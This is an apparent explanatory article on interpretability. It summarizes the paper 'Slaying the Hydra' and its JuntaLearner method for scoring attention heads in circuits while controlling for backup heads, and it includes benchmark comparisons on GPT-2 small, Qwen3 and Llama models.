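In October 2026, *Slaying the Hydra* offered a way to score a main component without letting its backups respond. The paper shares its first author with the work on INT, so it continues that work rather than checking it independently. The method borrows an idea from the philosophy of causation. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits the bottle, the bottle survives whenever Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw counts as a cause again.

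The fact that one holds fixed is called a witness. In a network, the witnesses W are nodes downstream of the node a, and the researcher pins them at their clean values while corrupting a:

NIE(a; W) = m(x_clean) − m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch, W = W_clean))

Suppose *a* is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the patch input, a backup *b* equals 1 − *a*, and *m* = *a* + *b*. Noising *a* lowers it to 0, but *b* rises to 1 and *m* stays at 1, so the ordinary score of *a* is 0. If *b* is held at its clean value of 0, *m* falls to 0 and the score of *a* is 1.

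In the IOI circuit, the name movers as a group had an ordinary score of 0.14, and the backups had 0.74. With witnesses, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60, which is the order one would expect from what the heads do in an undamaged run.

Pinning can also hide real causes. If a affects m only through b, pinning b reduces a's score to zero. Pinning every later node turns the indirect effect into a direct effect, which suits name movers because they write directly to the output. It suits induction heads much less, because their influence must pass through later heads. Researchers seldom know in advance which later nodes are backups and which transmit the effect, so Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues average over randomly chosen witnesses.

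### Learning which sets matter

They also average over sets of nodes that they patch together, because a main head and its backup reveal their joint effect when both are in the set. Testing all possible sets would take far too long. Their method, JuntaLearner, learns which sets are worth testing:

1. Give every head a trainable score, starting at zero.
2. Add random noise to the scores and select the k highest. Repeat this to draw several sets.
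3. Corrupt each set, pin a chosen share of the later heads outside it (possibly none), and measure how far the metric falls.
4. Use gradients to raise the scores of heads that make sets more damaging, then draw new sets.
5. Reduce k when the top of the ranking has settled or the steps for that size have run out.

Selecting the k highest scores has no useful gradient, so the backward pass uses a smooth approximation. In GPT-2 small, k falls from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1. Large sets reveal effects that appear only when several heads fail together, and small sets help distinguish the heads within a good set. The final ranking sums the gradients from all steps, after scaling them and limiting any single step's influence.

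The researchers tested JuntaLearner on five tasks, including IOI, agreement and two-digit addition, in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Besides faithfulness, they measured "kill", the share of performance lost when they corrupt the circuit, and "net", which is kill minus the average damage to the other tasks. They averaged each measure over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits more weight than the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark does. Higher scores are better.

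| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each case | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact noising of single heads | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| MAttr, another trained method | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner barely differs from exact noising, the score whose weaknesses it was meant to fix. The top row is higher partly because it uses the best-scoring settings for each model, task and measure from a search over 572 training runs. The clearest support for patching sets is that, on all three models, starting JuntaLearner with large sets and shrinking them did better than training it on single heads throughout.

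The evidence for witnesses is weaker, and none of the three standard settings in the table pins any. In a statistical model that the researchers fitted to their runs, pinning all eligible heads lowers all three measures in GPT-2 small and Llama. In Qwen3, it improves net but reduces kill and faithfulness. The researchers have no principled explanation for this difference. One likely reason for the poor results is that heads that act through later heads lose credit.

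On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a single untuned run of JuntaLearner beat MAttr on kill and net. Its circuits also stayed closer to the full model's behaviour, with an average distance (CMD) of about 0.24, against 0.92 for MAttr. MAttr did better on faithfulness when small circuits were given more weight. Each method has an advantage on the metric that resembles its training, since JuntaLearner trains by corrupting the circuit, as kill does, and MAttr trains by corrupting everything else, as faithfulness does.

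JuntaLearner is faster than exact noising only in large models, because its number of passes does not depend on the number of heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, it took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact noising. In the two smaller models, it was two to eight times slower than exact noising. The main experiments covered only attention heads, so they do not show how well the method would work on MLP neurons or SAE features, which are far more numerous.
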